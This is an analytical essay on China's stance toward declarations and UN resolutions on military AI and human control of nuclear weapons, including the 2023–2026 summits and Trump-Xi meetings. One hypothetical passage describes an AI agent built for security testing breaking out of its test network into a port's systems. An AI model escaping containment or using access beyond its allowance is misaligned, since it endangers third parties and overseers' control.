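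Some American analysts also think authorship is decisive. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute told Fox News (2024) that China is "always wary" of any international agreement that it did not help to design. But he also said in the same interview that China sees these efforts as attempts to limit its military use of AI, which would be a reason to stay out whoever wrote the text. Wang reported a similar view in 2023 in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, in which analysts said China was more interested in discussions than in limiting its military options.

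### Does a rival's name make a proposal look worse?

"Reactive devaluation" is psychologists' term for the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger of Stanford University discussed it in *Barriers to Conflict Resolution* (1991). The best-known experiment on it was about nuclear weapons. In 1986 Stillinger, Ross and colleagues stopped passers-by in the San Francisco Bay Area and described a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to make deep cuts in their nuclear arsenals. The plan was similar to one that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had proposed.

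The researchers varied only the plan's supposed author. When they attributed it to President Ronald Reagan, 90 per cent of people thought it at least fair to the United States, compared with 80 per cent when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44 per cent when they attributed it to Gorbachev.

Later studies found the same tendency in other disputes. Stanford students who wanted the university to divest from companies doing business in South Africa thought less of a compromise if they believed the university was about to adopt it. In 2002 Ifat Maoz, Ross and two colleagues published an experiment in which Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace proposal lower when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. These studies support the general idea but don't exactly repeat the 1986 survey. Ross also worked on all of them, and the original team never published its full report,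 so the evidence is less independent and harder to check than its fame suggests.

The results also do not show that people were unreasonable. A passer-by with a minute to think and no knowledge of missiles could sensibly guess that a Soviet plan favoured the Soviet Union. Experts can have good reasons for the same suspicion. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that in the 1980s American governments used the language of "strategic stability" while adapting the concept to shift the nuclear balance in their favour. A Soviet official who distrusted an American proposal for that reason would have had some justification, and a Chinese official who has studied the period could apply the same reasoning to a text on military AI.

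A government also decides differently from a pedestrian. Chinese diplomats can read every clause of the Declaration and consult lawyers, so they have less need to judge it by who wrote it. Surveys of private opinion also don't measure some of their reasons for refusing. For example, a diplomat might think a text harmless but advise against endorsing it because Beijing would seem to be following Washington's lead.

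But expertise does not necessarily protect people from such tendencies. Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, compared how political elites and ordinary citizens responded to the same experiments, and found in 2022 that the two groups usually responded in much the same way. These studies can establish at most that reactive devaluation is plausible among Chinese officials. They cannot show that it happened in 2023 or how much it mattered.

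China's acceptance of the nuclear principle in Lima also counts against the strong version of this idea, that a rival's name on a proposal is enough to make China reject it. Beijing knew the principle came from the United States, because an American official had publicly asked China to adopt it only six months earlier. But after Lima, the principle was presented to the Chinese public as something Xi and Biden had affirmed together, and nobody in China had to endorse an American document.

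### Two American initiatives that China stayed out of

Other cases help, imperfectly, to separate the effect of who wrote a text from the effect of what it would require China to give up. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of ground-launched missiles against satellites, then asked the UN General Assembly to support the idea. China voted against the resolution. Mallory Stewart said in an interview, *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (Kimball and Giacomo, 2024), that some 155 countries had supported it and 37 had made national commitments.

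China already had its own text, a draft treaty against weapons in space that it had submitted with Russia in 2008 and updated in 2014. Stewart objected that the draft contained no agreed definition of a space weapon and no way to check compliance. She preferred to start with limits on destructive tests, because other states can see the missile launch and the debris.

Her criticism is sound, but each side had also chosen to address a problem that suited it. The Chinese-Russian draft would ban placing weapons in orbit, where Beijing fears American missile defences, but not developing ground-launched missiles like the one China used to destroy a satellite in 2007. The American initiative would stop tests of those missiles but would not restrict weapons in orbit. China's vote therefore fits an objection to American authorship and a wish to keep testing equally well. China also cast that vote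 at the UN, the forum it says it prefers.

President George W. Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in 2003 so that governments could cooperate to stop ships, aircraft and vehicles carrying materials for weapons of mass destruction. The United States and ten other states issued its principles and then invited all other states to support them, much as Washington later did with the Declaration. More than 100 governments have joined, but China has stayed out and has questioned whether some of the searches would be legal.

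China's decision to stay out of the initiative again fits an objection to who wrote it, but China also had obvious practical reasons. The initiative could have led to searches of ships near China's coast and of cargo bound for North Korea, its neighbour and ally. China did join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, although seven other states, including the United States, had founded it in the 1970s to control nuclear exports. China's State Council Information Office describes China as an active participant in revising the group's guidelines. So China can accept rules that others wrote, at least when membership lets it help revise them.

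### Texts from Western capitals that China supported

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is what China did on 1 November 2023. Kamala Harris announced the first endorsers of the Political Declaration that day, and China was not among them. But China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of advanced AI, at a summit in Britain the same day. Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023) reports that 28 governments signed, while MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) gives 30 signatories.

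China had excuses not to sign the declaration. Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, had said that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions for "like-minded countries". Qin An, a Chinese security scholar, told the Global Times that Western countries were following the American strategy of forming a "small circle" against China. Yet Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session, and his government signed. Li Zonghui, another Chinese scholar quoted in the same article, expected people to look back on the declaration as the origin of AI governance.

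Both texts were non-binding and came from Western governments. But the Bletchley Declaration did not set rules for armed forces, and China attended the summit that issued it. Because Britain was the host, China could sign without endorsing American leadership, even though the United States signed too. The comparison shows that Western origin did not keep China out, but it can't show which of the other differences mattered.

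The Paris AI summit of February 2025 supports the same conclusion. France hosted it with India as co-chair, and about sixty countries, including China, supported a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The statement dealt mainly with civilian matters such as development and access, on which China likes to present itself as a champion of poorer countries. India's role also made the summit less purely Western than Bletchley. The American refusal may have made signing more attractive to China, because it could look more cooperative than the United States.

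Neither of these texts was American, so they don't show whether China objects to American drafts in particular. China's co-sponsorship of an American resolution on AI in March 2024 is strong evidence that it doesn't. The General Assembly adopted that resolution in the same week that the Political Declaration's supporters held their first plenary meeting outside Washington.

American officials had made the resolution easier to accept by leaving out military uses. A senior official told reporters that this was a "purposeful choice" made to win consensus, according to Breaking Defense. UN members had also been able to negotiate the wording before the vote, which China had not done with the Declaration. So China was willing to put its name to an American text if the subject was civilian and China had some chance to influence the result.

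An author's nationality doesn't decide whether China will support a text, but it probably matters more when the subject is military and the author is the rival China expects to fight. Being able to change the wording also seems to matter, although China has never said which changes would have persuaded it to endorse the Declaration.

Some Chinese scholars now treat the Lima principle as partly China's own. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) proposes that the two countries encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle and promote it together at the UN. Britain and France had already adopted it in 2022.

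## Does it matter where a text is agreed?

Chinese officials often say that rules for military AI belong at the United Nations. China affirmed human control of nuclear weapons at a meeting of two presidents in Lima but declined to endorse a document from an invitation-only summit, so the setting may well matter to it. But in 2023 it endorsed a document from the same series of summits, and in 2025 it abstained on a UN resolution about human control of nuclear weapons that cites China's affirmation in Lima.

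### What each setting offers China

When the Chinese and American presidents meet, nothing appears as a shared view unless both agree to it, so China can reject any wording. Its leader also appears as the equal of the American president. Afterwards, only the United States has a direct claim to ask how China is carrying out what it agreed to.

At an invitation-only summit, the hosts choose the guests and decide when the text is finished. China can suggest changes, but the hosts can go ahead without its agreement, as they did in Seoul. Each government then either endorses the whole text or stays off the list of endorsers.

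The UN has several bodies with different rules. In the General Assembly, each of the 193 members has one vote, and disarmament resolutions are not binding. A government can abstain, ask for a separate vote on a single paragraph, and explain its position afterwards. On some subjects, China can count on wide support there. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records that on 1 December 2025 the Assembly voted 123 to 52, with 5 abstentions, for early work on a space weapons treaty based on the draft by China and Russia.

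But China cannot stop the Assembly from adopting a text. On the same day, members passed a Japanese resolution on nuclear disarmament by 147 votes to 5, with China voting against. China also faces criticism there. A month earlier, in the Assembly's disarmament committee, the American delegate accused China of building up its nuclear forces "rapidly and opaquely", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

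China has more power where members decide by consensus, because a single objection can block a text. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and the talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons both work this way. Not every UN body does, so how to read a Chinese official's praise for the UN depends on which body he is referring to.

### Three summits, one endorsement

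The REAIM summits are the closest thing to a test of the forum explanation, because their format changed little while China's answer did.

The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the first REAIM summit in The Hague, with South Korea as co-host. About 2,000 people attended from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). The organisers did not invite Russia, TechSpot reported. China endorsed the summit's Call to Action, though it had several reasons not to. The United States had shot down a Chinese balloon off the American coast twelve days earlier, and it used the summit to present its own Political Declaration. China also recommended working through the UN instead, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*.

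A strong version of the forum explanation, that China refuses any military AI text from outside the UN, is therefore wrong. Russia's exclusion did not keep China away either.

The published counts of supporters differ a little. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* lists 57 states, including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia. Sterling's (2023) *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* gives more than 60. TechSpot's statement that every participant except Israel signed is probably wrong, because Courthouse News reported that twenty attending states had not signed by the end of the summit.

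The third summit, which SIPRI notes was postponed, took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 signed its outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, on the day, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. (China had endorsed the 2023 text, contrary to the same report.) RSIS (2026) counted 40 supporters later that month, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45. The United States, which had endorsed both earlier texts, did not endorse this one, and neither did China.

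| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Netherlands, with South Korea | South Korea, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and Britain | Spain |
| Countries attending | About 80 | 96 | 85 |
| Endorsements | About 60 | 61, later 63 | 35, later 45 |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
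| Russia | Not invited | Not invited | Did not endorse |

About three-quarters of the countries present endorsed the first text, two-thirds the second, and just over half the third. China left the series early, but support was also falling among other countries.

The change of hosts makes it harder to attribute China's behaviour in Seoul to the forum. China had endorsed the outcome of the first summit, and the second was less Western because Singapore and Kenya had joined the organisers. If China mainly objected to small groups of Western governments setting rules, it should have found Seoul slightly easier to accept.

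### What did the later texts add?

The Call to Action was easy to support. Courthouse News describes 25 points on matters such as sharing good practice and drawing up national frameworks, along with the principle that humans should remain responsible and accountable for decisions. The text (REAIM, 2023) says that the use of military AI "differs per state" and that all states, "especially developing countries", should be able to benefit. China makes the second point in most of its own statements on AI. Sterling reported complaints from human rights experts that the Call did nothing about drones that could kill without human intervention.

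The Call had no nuclear clause. The Blueprint added one, along with fuller passages on conventional forces and a mention of the American Political Declaration.

The added content is therefore the best available explanation for China's change of position between 2023 and 2024, though nobody can say which addition was the reason. The nuclear principle alone is unlikely to be, since Xi affirmed a narrower form of it two months later. The wider nuclear wording, the paragraphs on conventional forces and the mention of the American text all remain possible reasons.

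The forum may still have made the content harder for China to accept. A summit that only encourages discussion does not compete with the UN. Once it starts to produce principles that supporters expect others to follow, a government that wants the UN to write the rules has more reason to withhold its support. China could have held the same view of the REAIM summits throughout, and objected only when it thought their texts were beginning to matter. By the end of 2024, China also had an alternative forum, because the General Assembly had taken up military AI, which it had not done when the first summit met.

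*Pathways to Action* took a similar approach. Its 20 principles include clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing, and sharing information on national oversight "where consistent with national security", according to Dawn. That last condition would have let China keep almost anything secret. The opening is also favourable to armed forces. It says that AI "can and should contribute" to peace and security, and can reduce danger to personnel and help protect civilians (REAIM, 2026).

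China's absence from this list suggests that American authorship was not its only reason for staying out of such declarations. The United States had neither hosted the summit nor endorsed the result, so China could have joined without following an American lead, as it had at the Paris AI summit a year earlier. But the American absence also made staying out much less embarrassing.

The list of supporters partly supports China's complaint about small groups. Of the 45 governments, 24 belong to NATO, and another four (Australia, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea) are American treaty allies. India, Israel and the three largest military powers are missing. But Pakistan endorsed the text, so it evidently did not see the summit as a Western club to avoid. Pakistan has nuclear weapons, buys most of its arms from China and is one of Beijing's closest partners.

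Some countries were absent for reasons other than the content or the invitation list. According to Dawn, several people at A Coruña told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. That would explain some of the missing signatures better than anything in the text, but it doesn't obviously explain China's.

### How China and the United States voted at the UN

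If China objects to the forum, it should support similar texts at the UN, where it has had several chances to do so. The table shows votes in the full General Assembly. These may differ by a few from the votes cast weeks earlier in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament.

| Resolution | Date | For, against, abstaining | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the military domain | 24 December 2024 | 159, 2, 5 | Did not oppose | Did not oppose |
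| Lethal autonomous weapons | 2 December 2024 | 166, 3, 15 | Did not oppose | Did not oppose |
| AI in the military domain | 1 December 2025 | 167, 5, 5 | For, unless absent | Against |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 1 December 2025 | 164, 6, 7 | Abstained | Against |
| AI in nuclear command and control | 1 December 2025 | 118, 9, 44 | Abstained | Against |

The UN resolution on AI in the military domain is the best match for the REAIM texts because the Netherlands and South Korea, which began the REAIM summits, also sponsored the resolution. In 2025, five countries voted against it and five abstained. China was in neither group, so it voted in favour unless its delegation missed the vote. China therefore appears to have supported a text from these two governments at the UN, although it would not support a similar one at a summit.

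This is weaker evidence for the forum explanation than it first appears. According to the United Nations, the Assembly decided to hold informal exchanges in Geneva, where states could share their views on a report by the Secretary-General, including its account of existing and proposed norms. Voting for these exchanges didn't commit a government to test, train or disclose anything. The Blueprint had more substance, so China's two choices also fit the view that it supports whatever commits it to the least.

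Washington moved the other way, endorsing the Blueprint under Biden but opposing even the talks under Trump. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation as saying that the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. China has therefore easily looked like the more cooperative of the two powers at the UN while giving up little.

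China was less cooperative on autonomous weapons. The 2025 resolution called on the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to work towards finishing the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that the First Committee vote was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. China abstained in the full Assembly vote, as did Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

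The setting can't explain that abstention. The resolution came before the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, and it sent the work to a forum that China had used for its proposals on autonomous weapons in 2021 and 2022. China probably abstained because of a disagreement over scope. It had offered to consider a ban on a tiny category of weapons, while most of the resolution's supporters want an instrument that covers many more.

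### The nuclear resolution

Mexico wrote the 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as partners. Brazil and Indonesia were among the additional co-sponsors, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). No nuclear-armed state sponsored it, and it came to a vote in the UN's most inclusive body. So China could not object that the United States had written the text or that only a small group of invited states had taken part.

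The preamble to the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) takes note of the affirmation that China and the United States made in Lima on 16 November 2024 and urges "other similar explicit declarations".

China abstained in the committee on 31 October 2025 and again in the Assembly on 1 December. The committee vote was 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions.

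The wording is a plausible reason. The Assembly demanded human "control and oversight" over command, control and communications systems as a whole, whether or not they contain AI. Under that wording, a government has less room than under the Lima sentence to argue that only the final decision needs human control.

The resolution also urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish doctrines that put this control into effect, and to tell other governments how they are carrying it out. They would do so voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". But China is secretive about its nuclear buildup, so it would still find the request unwelcome.

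The burden on China's forces is a weaker explanation for one of the votes. In a separate vote on the fourth operative paragraph, which only puts the subject on the following year's agenda, China again abstained. The committee adopted the paragraph by 101 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Another year's debate would not restrict any missile or computer, but it would give other governments a regular occasion to ask about Chinese systems, which Beijing may have wanted to avoid. China also abstained on a preambular paragraph about technical failures in AI, such as malfunctions and misleading outputs.

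The abstentions look less pointed when compared with the other votes. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against in the Assembly, while China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*. So Britain, France and the United States, which in 2022 were the first to promise to keep humans in control of nuclear use, opposed a UN demand for human control, while China, which they had urged to make the same promise, abstained.

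Governments that had backed the Blueprint's nuclear clause also split in the committee vote. The Netherlands, Spain and Japan abstained, as did most NATO members. Kenya and Singapore voted in favour, while Britain, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit with them, voted against. An abstention is therefore weak evidence of whether a government accepts the basic principle.

India's explanation is helpful because its position resembles China's. The Indian delegate told the committee that people would make decisions to use nuclear weapons, but India abstained because the resolution's concepts lacked a common interpretation, because AI might improve nuclear command and control, and because India did not want to stigmatise a whole technology. Japan wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the sponsors had given up much of the original ambition,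 and said that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back".

China also explained its votes on the nuclear and autonomous weapons drafts, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). Any reading based only on the votes and the wording is provisional, because China's explanation could confirm it or suggest a different one.

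Still, the resolution makes it easier than most cases do to tell the explanations apart. It was put forward in the forum China says it prefers, no rival had written the text, and China had affirmed the principle a year before. But the principle now covered more activities, and governments would have to explain more. China did not oppose the resolution, but the choice of forum and the lack of American authorship were not enough to win its vote.

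### A pledge from all five nuclear powers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only the five permanent members of the Security Council as nuclear-weapon states. A joint pledge from these five would lie between a two-leader statement and a UN resolution. It would cover the largest arsenals, and each of the five could veto the wording.

The obvious place to seek one is the treaty's review conference, which normally meets every five years. Britain, France and the United States made their own promise there in 2022, and Washington later asked China and Russia to match it. By the time of the Assembly's resolution, four of the five nuclear-weapon states had publicly affirmed human control. The resolution's preamble notes the sentence that China shares with the United States and, separately, the broader wording used by Britain and France. It mentions no Russian affirmation.

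The Assembly tried to bring the subject to the treaty's members. In the resolution's third operative paragraph, it stressed the need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and listed meetings of parties to relevant treaties as one place to develop them. Before the 2026 review conference, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprinted the operative paragraphs but left out the preamble, as it does with all such texts. A delegate relying on the book would have found the broad demand but not the two narrower affirmations that the nuclear powers had already made.

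Those affirmations would be an easier starting point than the demand, but a review conference is a difficult place to turn them into a joint pledge. About 190 governments take part, and by custom they adopt a final document only by consensus. In 2022, Russia blocked the entire document over its wording on a nuclear power station in Ukraine. Governments without nuclear weapons may also resist a pledge that seems to commit the five to keeping their arsenals safely instead of getting rid of them. In *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, the Observer Research Foundation (2026), an Indian think tank, lists rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states among the obstacles to progress after the resolution.

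China has already joined the other four powers in promising not to target nuclear weapons at any state, so a five-power setting is acceptable to it in principle. China might find that setting less attractive than Lima for this subject, because the three Western powers share wording that China has never adopted and Russia has affirmed nothing comparable. If China accepted the Western wording, it would leave Russia, its closest partner among the five, on its own. This is a guess about diplomatic convenience. A joint text as short as the Lima sentence would also avoid much of the problem.

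### Is praise for the UN a way to delay?

Some critics think China recommends the UN because little happens there. A government that asks for a universal process can say no to a summit and look principled rather than obstructive, and it may not have to do anything for years.

China's statements give this suspicion some support. In October 2025, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's director general for arms control, praised the UN's "irreplaceable role" in peace and security (Sun (2025), in *Statement at the General Debate by Mr. SUN Xiaobo*). A few weeks later, his delegation called the Conference on Disarmament "the single multilateral disarmament negotiating forum" (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), in *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Disarmament Machinery*). The conference has not completed a treaty since 1996. In the same statement, the delegation welcomed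 the return of five subsidiary bodies but acknowledged that they had failed to agree on substantive reports. The conference also has only 65 members, fewer than the number of countries that came to Seoul. If China objects to the summits because too few states take part, its high praise for a smaller body is hard to explain.

The talks on autonomous weapons show how slow consensus can be. Governments began discussing them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2014. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining such weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) calls this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. In November they pledged to develop regulations by 2028, but AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they made no firm commitment to rein in the weapons.

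China was not the main obstacle at the UN talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and says the result left open whether any future measures would be binding. China could have blocked the September definition but did not. It may have wanted the talks to succeed, or it may have preferred delay and been happy to let Washington and Moscow cause it and take the blame.

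China does sometimes want the UN to make law. For example, it has long pressed for negotiations on the space treaty it proposed with Russia.

China answers the charge of delay by arguing that rules on military AI need the consent of everyone they affect. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate*, Shen (2025) warned the First Committee of "bloc confrontation" and division as digital technology and AI change global security. China's white paper took the same position a month later.

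There is a good argument that it matters where a text is agreed. A promise by 45 governments does little to prevent an arms race if the United States, China, Russia, India and Israel have not made it. States that did not take part in a summit also have no reason to feel bound by its decisions, and if different groups write different rules, each government can choose the set that suits it. A text that the main military powers accept could therefore be more useful than one they ignore, even if it takes longer to agree.

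But universal participation does not produce that acceptance by itself. Every state could vote in the Assembly on nuclear command and control, but none of the nuclear powers supported the result. Smaller groups can also start a norm that others adopt later, as China did when it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

The Lima statement is also awkward for China's argument, because it was an agreement between only two governments, not a universal one. Beijing could reply that the two presidents spoke only about their own weapons, whereas the summit texts set out how every army should behave. That distinction is reasonable and makes China's position more coherent than a simple preference for the UN. It implies that China objects to the forum mainly when others claim to write general rules there. But it doesn't explain China's abstention in the Assembly, where the rule was general and every government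 had a vote.

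## Has China accepted broader military AI language from Washington alone?

In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should start without a human involved. Such an agreement would cover far more than nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account of the meeting doesn't mention military operations, so Bessent's claim shouldn't be treated as an agreed text unless Beijing confirms it.

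In Lima, China dealt with the American president alone and the main subject was narrow, so either fact could explain why it agreed. Trump and Xi met again in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. These meetings were also bilateral, but the two governments were free to take up a wider subject. If the bilateral setting matters most to China, it should have been willing to accept more at these meetings than it accepted in Seoul. China had already agreed in Lima to one general sentence on developing military AI prudently and responsibly, so the test is whether it has since agreed to anything that restricts what an army may do.

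### Beijing in May

Trump's state visit from 13 to 15 May was the first by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Two days later, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), which says the leaders agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". In nuclear policy, strategic stability usually means that neither side would gain by striking first. But the leaders applied the phrase to the whole relationship, and the fact sheet introduces their agreements as good for "businesses and consumers around the world", so the phrase should not be read as a nuclear promise.

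Answering a question on 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on it, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website. His published answer is about developing and governing AI for the good of everyone and does not mention weapons.

People close to Chinese policymaking had wanted such a dialogue for some time. In January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences urged the two governments to revive their official AI talks, and in February Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, called for cooperation on catastrophic risks, the newsletter aisafetychina reports. So Beijing probably needed little persuading. The timing was also good, since the two countries had spent six months easing their trade dispute. A contributor to *What Trump and Xi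 achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum published by Stanford's DigiChina, notes that Washington had relaxed some limits on AI chips and that China had suspended its export controls on rare earths until November.

However, a promise to talk does not restrict any country's forces. The May meeting shows that China was willing to discuss AI with the Trump administration, as it had been with Biden's.

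### Washington in September

The talks began before Xi's return visit. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported on 4 September that the two sides were preparing their first official meeting devoted entirely to AI since Trump returned to office. The Treasury secretary was to lead the American side, a choice that makes more sense if Washington meant to handle AI alongside trade than if it meant to negotiate about armed forces.

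At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that China and the United States had the capability and the responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails.

The roles had changed since 2024, when American officials asked China to affirm human control. The principle Xi accepted in Lima was that a person decides whether to use a nuclear weapon. In Washington, the leaders were responding to warnings that AI could threaten humanity, and Xi was talking about keeping the technology as a whole under human control. A government could support that and still give its drones a great deal of autonomy.

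*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises the fact sheet on the results, which the White House published late the following night. The leaders agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred term. Their governments would hold a U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and set up a channel for communicating about SI incidents.

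China confirmed more of this than of anything else on AI that year. Both governments announced on 26 September that they would establish the incident channel and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Neither step limits what a weapon may do. Still, China gave no substantive answer when the Americans proposed a crisis hotline in late 2023, so by 2026 it was more willing to take a practical step with Washington than it had been under Biden.

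The channel might be useful if, for example, an American AI agent built to test computer security broke out of its test network and into the systems of a Chinese port. Chinese officials would see cranes stopping and suspect an attack. Washington could use the channel to tell them that the breach was an accident and explain how to shut the agent down. That would help only if the Americans noticed the breach quickly and were prepared to admit it, and if the Chinese believed them. An honest explanation would also reveal something about what the agent could do.

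The published terms leave most of this open. The fact sheet doesn't define an incident (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Before the summit, the Americans had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, which could include a military accident. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what notice each side would give the other. If an uncrewed boat fired on a foreign ship, officers might reasonably use either the AI channel or the military crisis lines, and uncertainty about which to use would be bad in an emergency.

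Washington also set a limit on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected "a globalist scheme of control", Stan reports. A bilateral rule on military AI would not necessarily be global governance, but an administration that talks this way is unlikely to press China for detailed commitments. If September produced no such rule, that would not show that China refused one.

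### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

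Xinhua attributed the AI sentence to Xi alone. Elsewhere in the same report, it wrote that "the two sides agreed" to map out an action plan for the relationship, but it did not use that wording for AI. After the Lima meeting, both governments had attributed the nuclear sentence to both presidents.

Trump said that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). But he also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports. He may see no contradiction, since a company or an army can choose its own guardrails.

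Bessent was much more specific the next day in an interview with the business channel CNBC. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report on AsiaOne, quotes him giving two versions of the agreement. In the first, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". In the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He introduced the second with "when it says", which may refer to a document but could also be a loose way of speaking.

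He was well placed to know what the leaders had discussed, because he had worked on the incident channel with Chinese officials and had just returned from Shenzhen. But he also had a reason to make the result sound substantial, since he was listing the trip's main achievements a day after Reuters wrote that it had produced few tangible victories.

Judging by one small precedent, an American announcement of agreed wording is a poor guide to the words China will then use. In September the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Eight weeks later, Xinhua's English account of Xi's remarks in Shenzhen said "artificial intelligence (AI)". Beijing may have accepted the American term only as the name of the dialogue, or its translators may have kept to their habits.

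Xi may have accepted the point about military operations privately and left it out of the public account. China's first summary of the Lima meeting also omitted a sentence on military AI, which the foreign ministry restored within hours. Or Xi may have said only what Xinhua reports, and the Americans applied it to military operations, which would make Bessent's account a loose paraphrase. The second explanation needs fewer assumptions, because a call for AI to remain under human control is broad enough to include military operations without naming them.

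The Reuters report of the interview includes no Chinese response. Eight days later, the headline on *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The sentence about military operations is therefore best treated as an American description of a conversation, unless a Chinese official or document repeats it.

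### "Major", "launched" and "involved"

Even if Bessent accurately described a real agreement, it can hardly cover "any military decisions". A rule that broad would require a person to take part each time a warship's automatic guns fired at an incoming missile, when the crew may have only seconds to react. The version about launching major operations is more plausible.

The word "major" excludes a lot. An invasion would qualify, and presumably so would a wave of missiles against air bases. A single drone strike probably wouldn't, although one strike on the wrong ship in the Taiwan Strait could start a war. "Major" suggests an operation's size more than its consequences, and Bessent gave no threshold. An army could also divide a campaign into many small operations and call none of them major. Using even one nuclear weapon would surely qualify, so the wording covers the case the presidents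 addressed in Lima.

The word "launched" covers only the start of an operation. Once an officer has started one, software could choose new targets, widen the attack or continue after the officer has lost contact, all without breaking the agreement. Most defensive fire would also fall outside it, because the enemy has launched the operation and the defender's machines are only responding. That is reasonable when a missile really is coming. But if the software mistakes a patrol aircraft for an attacker, it has fired first and may have started a war, and its owners could still say they hadn't launched an operation.

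"Involved" is weaker than "control". An officer who types in the coordinates is involved, and so is one who receives a message that the attack has begun. The Blueprint's nuclear clause calls for both control and involvement, which suggests that its drafters did not think involvement was enough. Bessent's other version refers to decisions "that SI makes". Taken literally, this means that the machine decides and a person takes some part, which is nearly the reverse of what the presidents affirmed in Lima. Bessent was probably speaking loosely, but the same words in a written text would be a step back from the Lima statement.

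The table applies three formulas to some cases where software acts with little or no human help. The entries are judgements about ordinary meaning, and "arguable" means a government could defend either answer.

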